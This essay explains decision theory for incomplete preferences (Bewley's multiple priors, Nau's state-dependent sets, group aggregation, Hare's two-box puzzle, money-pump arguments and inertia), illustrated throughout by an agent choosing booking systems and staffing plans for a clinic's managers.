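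Bewley represents a person's preferences with one utility function and a set of probability distributions over the possible states of the world. The person prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. The set is convex (it contains every average of its members) and closed (it includes its boundary). If the set contains only one distribution, the person simply maximises expected utility.

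Suppose the clinic is deciding whether to arrange extra staff for the winter, when there may be a flu epidemic. The managers measure every result in hours saved, so they can compare any two results, but they can say only that the probability of an epidemic is between 0.2 and 0.5.

| Plan | Hours saved in an epidemic | Hours saved in an ordinary winter | Expected hours if the probability is 0.2 | Expected hours if the probability is 0.5 |
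|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra staff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency staff | 60 | −20 | −4 | 20 |
| On-call staff | 60 | −10 | 4 | 25 |

The expected hours are linear in the probability, so the agent needs to check only the two ends of the range. On-call staff are better than no extra staff at both ends, and therefore everywhere between them. Agency staff are worse than no extra staff if the probability is below 0.25 and better above that, so the clinic can't rank those two plans.

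When evidence arrives, the agent updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. Suppose the clinic sees a pattern of autumn test results that is four times as likely before an epidemic as before an ordinary winter. The range for the probability of an epidemic then moves from 0.2–0.5 to 0.5–0.8. Agency staff would now save an expected 20 to 44 hours, so the clinic prefers them to no extra staff.

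Bewley leaves the ordinary theory unchanged where the odds are known, so all the distributions in the set must assign the same probability to such events. He argues that if a person repeats a lottery with known odds many times, the average result comes close to its expected value, so departing from the theory would be foolish. He sees no comparable argument for completeness when the odds are unknown.

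He also wanted to explain why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. If the clinic put the probability of an epidemic at exactly 0.3 and a supplier put it at 0.45, both would expect to gain from a bet priced at 0.4. If instead the clinic's range is 0.2 to 0.5 and the supplier's is 0.3 to 0.6, no price gives both an expected gain under every probability in their own range. They would bet only if the lowest probability in one range were above the highest in the other.

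For choices where neither option is better, Bewley adds the assumption of inertia, which is that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer.

### Gaps in tastes and gaps in beliefs

In 2012, the economists Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella contrasted indecisiveness in tastes with indecisiveness in beliefs. The two have nearly the same mathematics, with the roles of utilities and probabilities swapped, but an agent should respond to them differently.

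To find out whether a gap is in beliefs or in tastes, the agent can ask the principal to suppose that the probabilities are known. If the managers assumed that the probability of an epidemic was exactly 0.3, they would prefer agency staff to no extra staff, because the expected saving is 4 hours. Their gap was therefore in beliefs. No such assumption helps to rank A and B. The gaps that Nielsen and Rigotti found remained in a similar test, so they were apparently gaps in tastes.

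A better forecast can fill a gap in the principal's beliefs, and the agent may well have one. If the managers trust the agent to judge the chance of an epidemic, it can use its own narrower range of probabilities and still serve their preferences. It has no similar expertise about how much the clinic should value a shorter wait, so if it fills that gap with its own estimate, it replaces the managers' values with its own.

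Some principals have neither a single probability distribution nor a single utility function. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) describes two ways to represent them. The agent can keep a set of probability distributions and a separate set of utility functions, and pair every member of one with every member of the other. This is convenient if the agent asked the principal about probabilities and utilities separately, as people often do in practice, though Nau finds no compelling set of axioms to justify it. Or the agent can keep a set of pairs, in which each probability distribution comes with its own utility function.

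Whether the agent stores each person's probabilities and utilities as a pair or keeps them in separate sets can affect which options it ranks. Suppose two board members, Anna and Ben, are considering a plan that shortens waits if there is an epidemic and otherwise wastes a day's work. Both count the wasted day as a loss of 1. Anna thinks an epidemic has a probability of 0.2 and values the shorter waits at 10, so she expects a gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Ben puts the probability at 0.6 and values the shorter waits at 2, so he expects a gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Both favour the plan. But an agent that kept separate sets would also combine Anna's probability with Ben's value, which gives a loss of 0.4, and would conclude that the board can't rank the plan against doing nothing.

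Pairs are harder to handle mathematically, because the average of two pairs is usually not a pair. In Nau's framework, the weight of an outcome in a given state is the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome. The average of Anna's and Ben's weights for shorter waits in an epidemic is (0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2)/2 = 1.6. Their average probability of an epidemic is 0.4, so the implied value of the shorter waits is 1.6/0.4 = 4. The same calculation for an ordinary winter gives about 7.3. The average values the same improvement differently in the two winters, although neither Anna nor Ben does.

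Nau proves that if we drop completeness from the standard axioms, we get a convex set of functions in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state. Only one member of the set has to be a genuine pair of a probability and a utility. To get a set made up entirely of pairs, he has to strengthen the axiom that preferences between outcomes don't depend on the state. Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni also published axioms in 2013 for preferences with several probabilities and several utilities. An agent that keeps pairs can compare two options by checking each pair in turn. It should be more careful about averaging the pairs to find a compromise, since the result may make little sense to anybody on the board.

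### Why gaps always cost some continuity

Dubra and colleagues count X as at least as good as Y even if the two tie on some of the functions. Bewley counts X as better only if it is strictly ahead under every distribution. Every theory of incomplete preferences has to choose how to treat such ties.

In 2011, Juan Dubra proved that if a principal's preferences satisfy independence and the principal prefers at least one lottery to another, then any two of completeness, the limit condition and the small-chance condition imply the third. The last two are forms of continuity. The limit condition requires that if mixtures of X and Y are at least as good as Z in proportions that approach some limit, then the mixture at the limit is at least as good as Z too. The small-chance condition requires that if X is better than Y, then X remains better when mixed with a small enough chance of any third lottery.

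To prove this, suppose that both continuity conditions hold, that X is better than Y, and that Z and Y are incomparable. (If preferences have any gap, independence lets us construct three lotteries like this.) As we gradually mix more of Z into X, the limit condition ensures that there is a last mixture that is at least as good as Y. This mixture can't be better than Y, because by the small-chance condition we could then add slightly more of Z and the result would still be better than Y. So it is exactly as good as Y. But it is made of Z and X, and X is better than Y, so by independence Z must be worse than Y. This contradicts the assumption that Z and Y are incomparable.

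A principal with gaps in its preferences therefore has to violate one of the two conditions. The clinic violates the small-chance condition when it compares its four equally safe systems. It prefers C to the coin toss between A and B-minus because C does better on waiting and equally well on staff time, where both score 7. A lottery that gives B-minus with probability ε and C otherwise scores 7 − 3ε on staff time, so the clinic cannot rank it against the toss, however small ε is.

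If the clinic instead required a strictly higher score on both scales, as Bewley's rule does, its preferences would satisfy the small-chance condition but violate the limit condition. Mixing any amount of the excellent system into C would make C better than the toss, but C alone would not be at least as good as it.

A builder can test for absolute priorities by asking the principal about smaller and smaller risks. If a tiny added risk changes the principal's answer from "better" to "worse", the principal may have an absolute priority. But if the answer changes to "I can't say", the principal's ranking may just be incomplete.

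### When completeness and continuity both fail

With D available again, the clinic's preferences violate completeness and both forms of continuity. The agent can represent them by a set of two ordered lists of criteria. One list has safety first and then staff time, and the other has safety first and then waiting. X is at least as good as Y exactly when X ranks at least as high as Y by both lists.

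This reproduces every judgement the clinic makes. D ranks above the other systems on both lists because it is safer. A and B tie on safety, and the two lists break the tie in opposite ways, so A and B are incomparable. B ranks above B-minus on both lists.

Dino Borie developed a theory of this kind in 2016. With a finite set of outcomes, if X is not at least as good as Y, some completion of the preferences satisfies independence and ranks Y above X. By Hausner's theorem, an ordered list of utilities represents that completion. Together, the lists from all such completions recover the original preferences, including which pairs are unranked. There may be infinitely many lists, though two are enough for the clinic.

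The lists can also order their priorities differently. A principal with two protected values may not have decided which takes precedence. The agent could keep one list that puts patients' privacy before their physical safety and another that reverses the order. It would then rank two options only when both lists rank them the same way, and would have to consult the principal about a choice between a leak and an injury.

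Ordinary utility functions can represent even such preferences, but the rule is more complicated. Leonetti proves a theorem that assumes only independence and the trivial condition that every lottery is at least as good as itself, without requiring transitivity or continuity. The theorem uses a family of sets of utility functions, and X is at least as good as Y exactly when every set in the family contains at least one function that gives X an expected utility at least as high as Y's.

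Suppose the clinic fills the gaps in its preferences by counting the points equally. For each whole number N, take the set of all scores that subtract a leak penalty of N or more. If X is safer than Y, every set contains some penalty large enough to favour X, but if X is less safe, the sets with high enough N contain no such penalty. The family of sets therefore represents an absolute priority exactly, which no single finite penalty could do. But it needs infinitely many penalties, and an ordered list is much simpler to program.

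### When the principal is a group

A set of utilities also suits a principal made up of several people. Suppose the clinic's receptionists care only about staff time and its doctors only about waiting. If the set contains one function for each group, the clinic prefers X to Y exactly when X is better for at least one group and worse for neither. Economists call this Pareto dominance. The agent never adds one group's utilities to the other's, so it doesn't need a common unit for them.

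In this case the receptionists prefer A, the doctors prefer B, and nobody is undecided. Asking either group more about its own preferences will not produce a ranking of A and B, because the clinic first needs a way to settle disagreements.

In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group adopts every ranking on which the members agree, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions. In 2015, Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon extended this result to members who each have a set of utility functions. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) summarises the extension as requiring every function in the group's set to be a weighted sum of functions, one from each member's set.

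That still allows a group to be more decisive than any of its members. Suppose every manager is torn between staff time and waiting, as described above. The clinic could adopt the equal-weights function alone and rank A above B. The clinic would then respect every ranking on which the managers agree, even though no manager prefers A to B.

Kurata and Nakamura rule this out with a second principle, that the group must not consider X at least as good as Y if no member does. They assume there are two outcomes that all the members' functions rank the same way. Their principle then holds exactly when, for every way of picking one function from each member's set, the group's set contains a weighted sum of the functions picked. If all the members have the same set of utilities and the group follows both principles, its set must match theirs, apart from differences of scale.

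The second principle also applies when only some members are undecided. Suppose the doctors prefer B to A and the receptionists can't rank them. The members don't agree on a ranking, so the ordinary principle doesn't apply. But no member considers A at least as good as B, so the agent must not treat A as at least as good as B on the clinic's behalf. The clinic may prefer B or remain undecided.

For an agent that serves a committee, this seems a reasonable safeguard against inventing preferences that none of its members hold. It doesn't help in the original dispute, where the receptionists firmly prefer A and the doctors firmly prefer B. Equal weights and weights of 0.4 and 0.6 both satisfy the two principles there but select different systems. The members' preferences do not determine the weights, so the clinic has to choose them or let the agent work with the whole set.

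## Choosing when several options are undominated

An agent that works with the whole set of utilities still has to buy one booking system. Suppose again that the choice is among A, B, B-minus and C, which all have the same leak probability, and that the managers have nothing more to say about how staff time compares with waiting. The agent then needs a rule for choosing among options that its principal cannot rank.

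### Removing dominated options

The least controversial rule is to reject any option if the clinic prefers another on the menu. B beats B-minus on both scales, so the agent rejects B-minus. It can't reject A, B or C under this rule, because A scores highest on staff time, B scores highest on waiting, and C beats A on waiting and B on staff time.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, cite the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between optimising and maximising. An optimiser looks for an option that is at least as good as every other, while a maximiser looks for one that is no worse than any other. When preferences are complete, the same options meet both standards. But the clinic has three maximal systems and no optimal one, so a program that searches for an optimal system will find nothing.

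### Requiring an option to be best under some weighting

A stricter rule allows an option only if it is best under some completion of the clinic's preferences. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, developed a rule of this kind, which he calls prospectism, and I. J. Good and Paul Weirich proposed similar ones. If staff time has weight w and waiting has weight 1 − w, the scores are

- A: 4 + 6w
- B: 8 − 3w
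- C: 5.9 + 1.1w

A and B tie at about 6.67 when w, the weight on staff time, is 4/9. A ranks first when w is higher, and B when it is lower. C scores 6.39 at the tie and never ranks first, so this rule removes C as well as B-minus. C scores higher than A under some weightings and higher than B under others, but no single weighting puts it above both.

A coin toss between A and B averages 7.5 for staff time and 6 for waiting. C scores 7 and 5.9, so the clinic prefers the coin toss to C. With a finite menu, an option is best under some positive weighting exactly when no lottery over the menu beats it, so no positive weighting makes C best.

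The clinic prefers the toss to C but prefers neither A nor B to C, which may seem odd. This pattern violates Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that, given natural constraints on incomplete preferences, this principle conflicts with independence.

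Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject Negative Dominance because of cases like a job offer with two pay packages. The first gives $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation. The second is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably take the first package because it is better on average in both respects, even if they can't rank it against either possible result of the second.

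Negative Dominance looks even worse when the principal is a group. If the receptionists care only about staff time and the doctors only about waiting, both groups expect more from the toss than from C and so prefer it, but Negative Dominance would forbid the clinic to prefer it. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, prove a general conflict between Negative Dominance and a weak principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. They conclude that we should doubt incomparability itself. But an agent's doubts don't make its principal's options comparable, so the agent has to give up one of the two principles, and Negative Dominance seems the easier one to give up.

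C is therefore a poor choice for an agent that is allowed to toss a coin. If the managers would not accept a coin toss, the case against C is weaker, because they do not prefer any single system to C and may want a compromise.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Two well-known rules favour compromises. Maximin selects the option whose lowest score is highest. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best available score on a scale. C falls short of A by 3 points on staff time and of B by 2.1 on waiting, so its largest regret is 3. Both rules select C. Including weighted averages of the two scales doesn't change this, because an option's lowest score and largest regret always occur on one of the two original scales.

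Suppose somebody multiplies every waiting score by ten, perhaps by recording tenths of a point. The clinic's preferences stay the same, but both rules change their selection.

| System | Lowest score | Largest regret | Lowest score, waiting × 10 | Largest regret, waiting × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | **10** | 40 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| B-minus | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| C | **5.9** | **3** | 7 | 21 |

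Maximin now selects A, because every system's lowest score is its staff-time score and A's is the highest. Minimax regret selects B, because the systems now differ much more in waiting than in staff time, and B has the best waiting score.

This happens because each function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so we can rescale one function without changing the other. On the original scores, maximin ranks C above B because C's waiting score of 5.9 is higher than B's staff-time score of 5, but the clinic's preferences give no basis for comparing those two scores. Minimax regret compares score differences across the two functions, so it needs a common unit but not a common zero. If we add 3 to every staff-time score, maximin switches from C to B, while minimax regret still selects C.

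Rescaling doesn't affect dominance, because dominance compares scores only within one scale. It also doesn't affect which options are best under some weighting. The multiplication by ten moves the staff-time weight at which A and B tie from 4/9 to 8/9, but A and B are still the only systems that can come first.

### What could fix the scales

The problem disappears if only the principal's beliefs are incomplete, because a single utility function then applies under every probability distribution. When the clinic was deciding whether to hire agency staff for the winter, the expected saving ranged from −4 to 20 hours, against 0 for no extra staff. Maximin selects no extra staff, because its worst expected saving is 0 rather than −4. Minimax regret selects agency staff, because hiring them loses at most 4 expected hours, while not hiring them could forgo 20. Counting in minutes instead of hours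 would change neither choice.

For gaps in tastes, expressing every function in the same unit isn't enough, because maximin's choice can depend on which unit is used. In the earlier case, the managers value a point of waiting at between 1 and 1.5 points of staff time. Measured in staff time, A is worth at least 14 points and B at least 13, so maximin selects A. Measured in waiting, A is worth at least 10.67 points and B at least 11.33, both at the higher rate, so maximin selects B.

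Many builders would rescale each function so that the worst option on the menu gets 0 and the best gets 1. C then scores 0.5 and 0.475, and both rules select it. But if a supplier adds a system that scores 0 for staff time and 4 for waiting, the staff-time scale stretches and B's scores become 0.5 and 1. Both rules then switch to B, even though nobody would buy the added system.

A better method is to fix two reference points that don't depend on which options are available, such as the clinic's current system and the best one it could hope for. The clinic would then have to judge that the step between them counts equally on both scales. The managers may be willing to make this value judgement even though they won't weigh staff time against waiting in general. The agent shouldn't make it for them by choosing a convenient unit.

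Even with fixed scales, the choice under minimax regret depends on which options are available. Adding a fifth system to the original four, with 15 points for staff time and 1 for waiting, raises C's largest regret to 8 but A's to only 5, so the rule now selects A. Maximin would still select C.

### One ranking to defend and another to act on

An agent can keep the principal's incomplete ranking and use a second, complete ranking whenever it has to choose. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) developed this idea in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* for a policymaker who knows what she values but not how likely the outcomes are. Her incomplete ranking contains what they call objectively rational preferences, which she could persuade any reasonable person to share, given her goals. Her complete ranking contains subjectively rational preferences, which nobody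 could persuade her are wrong.

Their analogy with the law explains why someone might need both. A criminal court convicts only on proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt and otherwise returns a default verdict. A civil court has no obvious default, so it has to decide for one party even when the evidence is much less conclusive.

The first ranking satisfies independence and may have gaps, though only where the outcomes are uncertain. The second is complete but satisfies only a weaker form of independence, which covers mixtures with an option whose result is the same in every state of the world. Two further axioms connect them:

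- Consistency: if X is at least as good as Y in the first ranking, it is also at least as good in the second.
- Caution: if an uncertain option is not at least as good as a constant one in the first ranking, the constant one is at least as good in the second.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that, under standard background conditions, the two rankings satisfy these axioms exactly when a single set of probability distributions and a single utility function generate both. The first is Bewley's ranking, which places one option at least as high as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The second is maximin, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set.

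In the winter example, the clinic can defend hiring on-call staff over hiring nobody, because on-call staff are the better option at every probability in its range. Under Consistency, that preference also holds in the second ranking. The clinic can't defend preferring agency staff to hiring nobody, or the reverse. Hiring nobody saves 0 hours whatever happens, so Caution ranks it above agency staff.

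Maximin also gives the agent a reason to hedge. Suppose one plan saves 10 hours only if there is an epidemic, another saves 10 hours only if there isn't, and the clinic has no idea which is more likely. Each plan's lowest expected saving is 0 hours. A coin toss between them has an expected saving of 5 hours whether or not there is an epidemic, so the toss ranks above both plans under maximin, even though the plans rank as equal. Full independence would forbid that. Gilboa and colleagues reply that the policymaker called the plans equal only because she had to give an answer, and she may refuse to let anyone draw further conclusions from a default.

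They also admit that Caution is extreme. A policy might gain one unit in every state of the world but one, where it loses a tiny amount. If the policymaker considers every probability distribution possible, maximin requires her to do nothing instead. Bales and colleagues call the version of maximin that ignores probabilities absurd for similar reasons. They add that in realistic decisions the worst possible outcome is often the same whatever one does, so the rule cannot distinguish between the options. Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as fundamental but treat Caution as one example among several. A policymaker could instead pick one distribution from the set and maximise expected utility with it.

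The theorem covers only gaps in beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that the two notions of rationality could also apply to gaps in tastes, but a maximin ranking of A, B and C would then need a justification for its scales. Separating the two rankings is useful even without maximin. An agent can tell the managers that it rejected B-minus because they prefer B, and that it picked A over B because somebody had to pick. The managers should be able to overrule the second decision without having to show that the agent made a mistake.

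*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) discusses a more permissive way to complete the ranking, due to Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper. X counts as at least as good as Y if it does at least as well under at least one distribution in the set. The resulting ranking is complete but not always transitive. If we apply the same rule to the clinic's two scales, B-minus is at least as good as A because of waiting, and A is at least as good as B because of staff time. But B-minus is not at least as good as B, which is better on both scales. So an agent can't justify choosing an option just by finding one point in that option's favour in each comparison.

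### Tossing a coin or adopting a weighting

If A and B are both undominated, the agent can pick one at random. *why not subagents*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that follow a "Caprice Rule". They reliably choose an option over a slightly worse version of it, but choose at random between options they don't rank.

Random choice has advantages when the agent acts for somebody else. It doesn't attribute a preference to the clinic, and it keeps the builder's tastes from influencing the result. If the receptionists want A and the doctors want B, a fair coin gives both groups the same chance. A person who picks arbitrarily between two holidays has only himself to satisfy, but an agent that always sided with the receptionists would have to justify that to the doctors.

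An agent that randomises over every undominated option can end up with a dominated lottery. Picking A, B or C with equal probability averages 7.33 for staff time and 5.97 for waiting, which is worse on both scales than an even chance of A or B. The agent should first remove the options that are not best under any weighting.

Tossing a separate coin for each choice can also produce a combination that is worse on every scale than another the agent could have chosen. Suppose the clinic makes two purchases on the same day. The first can gain either 10 points on staff time or 6 on waiting, and the second either 6 on staff time or 10 on waiting. The clinic can't rank the alternatives in either purchase. If the agent tosses a coin for each, there is a one-in-four chance that the clinic gains 6 points on each scale when it could have gained 10 on each.

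An agent that uses one weighting for both purchases avoids this. With equal weights, it chooses the 10-point gain both times. With a weighting that strongly favours one scale, it would gain 16 points on that scale and none on the other, which is lopsided but not dominated. A fixed weighting also gives the same answer every time, and the managers can read it, object to it and change it.

The drawback of weighting is that it ranks every pair of options, including those the clinic does not rank. With equal weights, the agent would treat A as better than B by exactly half a point and pay for A accordingly. Someone who later studied its purchases could easily conclude that the clinic had always valued a point of waiting as much as a point of staff time. In a dispute between two groups, the weighting could also favour the same group for years.

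The agent can combine the methods by drawing one weighting at random and applying it to all related purchases. This keeps the purchases consistent and gives both groups a chance. For a single choice between A and B, I see little wrong with either a coin toss or a published weighting if the managers agreed to the method beforehand.

### A small bonus in one of two boxes

Hare's best-known example tests whether an agent should ever be required to choose one option over another when it knows the results will be incomparable. Suppose a supplier has a contract for A and a contract for B, and flips a fair coin to decide which to seal in the left box and which in the right. The supplier then adds free training to the left box, which raises both scores by 0.1. The agent has to pick a box without looking inside.

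| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A with training (10.1, 4.1) | B (5, 8) |
| Tails | B with training (5.1, 8.1) | A (10, 4) |
| Average | (7.6, 6.1) | (7.5, 6) |

The left box has a higher expected utility, by exactly 0.1, under every utility function in the set. Yet if the managers could see inside the boxes, they would have no preference between them, whichever way the coin had landed.

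The clinic judges lotteries by their average scores, so it prefers the left box. The puzzle concerns principals who have expressed preferences only between sure outcomes, so the agent must work out what those preferences imply for lotteries. Hare offers two decision theories that resolve the puzzle differently, and he leans towards the one that requires taking the bonus.

He gives two arguments for taking it. First, the training counts in favour of the left box, and the agent knows of nothing that counts in favour of the right one. Second, if there were only one box, with A or B inside, the agent would obviously have to take it with the training rather than without. The choice between two boxes offers the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so the agent should take the training there too.

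Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, states the conflict more precisely. The left box is better than the same box without the training, whichever way the coin landed. Without the training, the left box would offer the same systems as the right box with the same probabilities, so the agent should be indifferent between them. The left box is therefore better than the right one, and anyone who permits choosing the right box has to reject one of these steps.

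Bales and colleagues permit taking the right box under a principle they call Competitiveness. An act is permissible if, in every state of the world, its result is no worse than any alternative's. The right box meets this condition because, whichever way the coin landed, the clinic would not prefer what the left box contains. In the one-box case, leaving the training behind gives a worse result in both states, so Competitiveness doesn't permit it. On their view, the two cases differ because permissibility depends on which outcomes occur in the same state, and a list of outcomes and probabilities omits this information.

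One reply to Hare's first argument imagines a person whose house has burnt down. A charity flips a coin to decide what to put in two boxes. On heads, the left box gets a voucher for a casual-clothes shop, the right box gets a voucher for a suit shop, and both get a suit. On tails, the vouchers are swapped and neither box gets a suit. The right box gets an extra dollar either way. The person strongly prefers the casual-clothes voucher with a suit to anything involving the suit-shop voucher. They should clearly take the left box, even though both boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box has the dollar. Reasons therefore have to concern whole outcomes, and we can't simply count the dollar in favour of the right box.

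This is a good objection to counting benefits separately, but it doesn't affect Doody's version of the argument, which compares whole outcomes throughout. So the dispute is about whether one should be indifferent between the boxes before anybody adds the training.

Francis and Gustafsson argue that one should. They call an outcome "nothing" if it is worse than both A and B in every respect. An agent should be indifferent between getting A on heads and nothing on tails, and getting nothing on heads and A on tails. The same holds with B in place of A. Neither comparison involves incomparable outcomes, so even a critic of Hare can accept this. The argument then uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

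| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | Nothing |
| Second | Nothing | B | A |
| Third | B | Nothing | A |
| Fourth | B | A | Nothing |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping "nothing" with A or B between two states, so the agent should be indifferent at every step. By transitivity, it should be indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth. These have the same result in state 3, so we can ignore that state. The two gambles then differ only in which of the other two states gives A and which gives B, and this is the choice between the two boxes without the training.

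Francis and Gustafsson reject the most tempting reason to permit the right box, which is that a fully informed manager would not mind it. They argue that we can't always adopt an attitude just because we know we would have it with full information. Suppose one gamble gives A plus a bonus if a fair coin lands heads and A alone if it lands tails, and another gamble does the reverse. Everybody should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though a fully informed person would prefer the one that gives the bonus.

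They also show the consequences of a stronger form of the rule, which requires a principal to prefer one option to another if it is better in some state and not worse in any. Suppose three sealed contracts could supply the clinic's systems as follows, with each state equally likely.

| Contract | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | A | B-minus |
| Second | B-minus | B | A |
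| Third | A | B-minus | B |

The first contract is better than the second in state 1 and incomparable with it in the other states. The second beats the third in the same way, and the third beats the first, so the preferences form a cycle. Competitiveness avoids this result because it only permits choices, but much the same intuition supports the stronger rule.

Taking the bonus has an awkward consequence too. In Doody's version, the prizes are a ski trip and a beach trip, and the bonus is $20. You can pay $2.50 for the box with the bonus, or roll a die. If you roll a 1, you get the other box, and on any other number you get the bonus box free. Paying gives you an even chance of either trip, plus $17.50. Rolling gives you the same chance of either trip, plus an average of $16.67. Paying is therefore better on every utility. But if the die would show 2 to 6, which is likely, paying leaves you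 with the same trip and $2.50 less than rolling. If it would show 1, rolling gets you a trip that is not worse than the one you would have paid for. Doody derives the requirement to pay from principles that don't rely on the disputed indifference, and thinks the most promising responses are to accept the requirement or to give up transitivity.

The case for taking the bonus seems stronger when an agent acts for someone else. If the principal is a committee of receptionists and doctors, both groups expect more from the left box, and an agent that took the right one would have to explain why it went against them all. An agent may also face many such choices. Over ten thousand choices, each with an independent coin flip, always taking the left box has about a 97 percent chance of producing higher totals on both scales than always taking the right. In a single choice, the clinic may never be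 able to say that the agent gave it the better box, but it would have had no reason to tell the agent to leave the training behind.

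## Acting over time without being led into a loss

The clinic's agent may have to make a series of choices, each depending on the one before. Suppose the clinic already uses B, and a supplier offers to replace it with A for free. The clinic doesn't prefer B to A, so the agent may accept. The supplier then offers to replace A with B-minus. The clinic doesn't prefer A to B-minus either, so the agent may accept again. The clinic started with a system that scored 5 for staff time and 8 for waiting, and now has one that scores 4 and 7. It is worse off on both scales, although it didn't consider either replacement worse than the system it gave up.

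Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump, because in the best-known version the victim pays for each trade. An agent with the tolerance rule described earlier prefers E to F, F to G and G to E. If it starts with E, it will pay a small fee to swap E for G, another to swap G for F, and a third to swap F for E. It ends up with E again, having paid three fees.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) holds that preferences are irrational if they expose a person to such losses, and he uses money-pump arguments to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. If he is right about completeness, the managers' inability to rank A and B is a fault in their preferences, and an agent that respects those preferences can be exploited.

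### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the agent may accept any swap for a system that isn't worse than the one it has. The agent can therefore end up with a loss, but it may also refuse B-minus. The supplier has then only exchanged A for B, which may not benefit the supplier. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and considers it a poor way to exploit an agent.

The agent also has to know in advance what the supplier will offer. Anyone can lose to a supplier who knows more than they do, and losing this way doesn't necessarily mean they are irrational.

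The most contested assumption concerns memory. Gustafsson holds that a choice should depend only on the options that are still available, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Once the agent has swapped B for A, B is no longer available. On this principle, when the supplier offers B-minus, the agent should ignore the fact that the clinic used to have B, because that is a sunk cost.

Given this principle, Gustafsson argues that the agent's mistake was to give up B. Accepting both swaps is irrational, because the clinic ends up with B-minus when it could have kept B, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. Taking B-minus in place of A was not irrational, since the clinic can't rank them, so the mistake must have been to swap B for A. And whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does afterwards, so swapping B for A is a mistake even if the agent later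 refuses B-minus.

A precautionary agent therefore keeps B, which defeats this pump. But Gustafsson constructs another pump that exploits the precaution. In the clinic's case, the supplier makes four offers, one at a time, and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Order of offers | System offered in place of B | Staff time | Patient waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B-minus | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | B-worse | 3 | 6 |
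| 3 | A | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | A-minus | 9 | 3 |

The agent can keep B by refusing all four offers, but it reasons backwards from the last one. The clinic can't rank B and A-minus, so if the agent reaches that offer, it might choose either. Refusing A could therefore leave the clinic with A-minus, which is worse than A, and could not get it anything better than A. So the agent would accept A.

When the supplier offers B-worse, the agent is therefore in effect choosing between B-worse and A. The clinic can't rank those two either, so the agent might take B-worse. Refusing B-minus could leave the clinic with B-worse and could not get it anything better than B-minus, so the agent accepts B-minus at once, although it could have kept B.

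Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if any possible series of offers would exploit them, however unlikely those offers are. Someone building a booking agent may care more about likely offers, but a supplier who learns how the agent chooses can design offers that exploit it, so the builder can't dismiss the problem as hypothetical.

Both pumps depend on the agent ignoring the options it has turned down. If it could trust itself to refuse A-minus after turning down A, it would have no reason to take A as a precaution.

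### Refusing to move without an improvement

An agent can also avoid both pumps by following Bewley's assumption of inertia, under which it leaves the status quo only for something the clinic prefers. An agent that has B refuses A, and it refuses all four offers in the longer series. Every swap it accepts is an improvement, so a series of swaps can't leave the clinic worse off than at the start.

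Bewley gives three versions of what counts as the status quo for someone who plans ahead. In the first, a new option appears that she had given no chance of appearing. The status quo is her existing plan, and she changes it only if the new plan is better. In the second, she expects new options to appear and chooses a plan that uses each of them only if using it is better than not using it. Bewley proves that she can find an undominated plan of this sort if, roughly speaking, the new options are independent of everything else she has to decide. In the third and loosest version, she makes rough plans, because nobody can plan for everything, and abandons them only when she sees an improvement.

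Bewley argues that inertia is consistent with rationality, but he concedes that rationality doesn't require it. It would be just as rational to choose a plan that is incomparable with one's starting position.

In 2005 the economist Michael Mandler defended the related view that people who stick with the status quo can make intransitive choices without harming themselves. An agent that follows inertia keeps B-minus when the supplier offers A, and keeps A when the supplier offers B, but swaps B-minus for B. If we treated each choice as a preference, the agent would count as preferring B-minus to A, A to B, and B to B-minus. Yet it loses nothing, because each time it either keeps what it has or gets something better.

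However, inertia can make the agent miss an improvement that takes two steps. Suppose the clinic has B-minus, and the supplier will offer A and then, if the agent accepts, offer B in exchange for A. The agent refuses A because it isn't better than B-minus, so it is never offered B. Planning ahead doesn't help, since if the agent accepted A in order to reach B, inertia would then require it to keep A. Bewley's proof doesn't cover this case, because the offer of B depends on the agent having accepted A.

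Bewley also gives an example of a missed opportunity. A person will earn 3 units of income in a bad year or 5 in a good one, and must decide now how much to borrow against it. She thinks the probability of a bad year is between 1/6 and 1/3. If she ignores the possibility that somebody will later sell her insurance, borrowing 2 units is an undominated choice. An insurer then offers her 2 units in a bad year for each unit she gives up in a good one. She refuses because the insurance would make her worse off if the probability of a bad year is 1/6. Had she planned for the offer, however unlikely it was, she could have borrowed slightly more and bought a little insurance, which would have raised her expected utility at every probability in her range.

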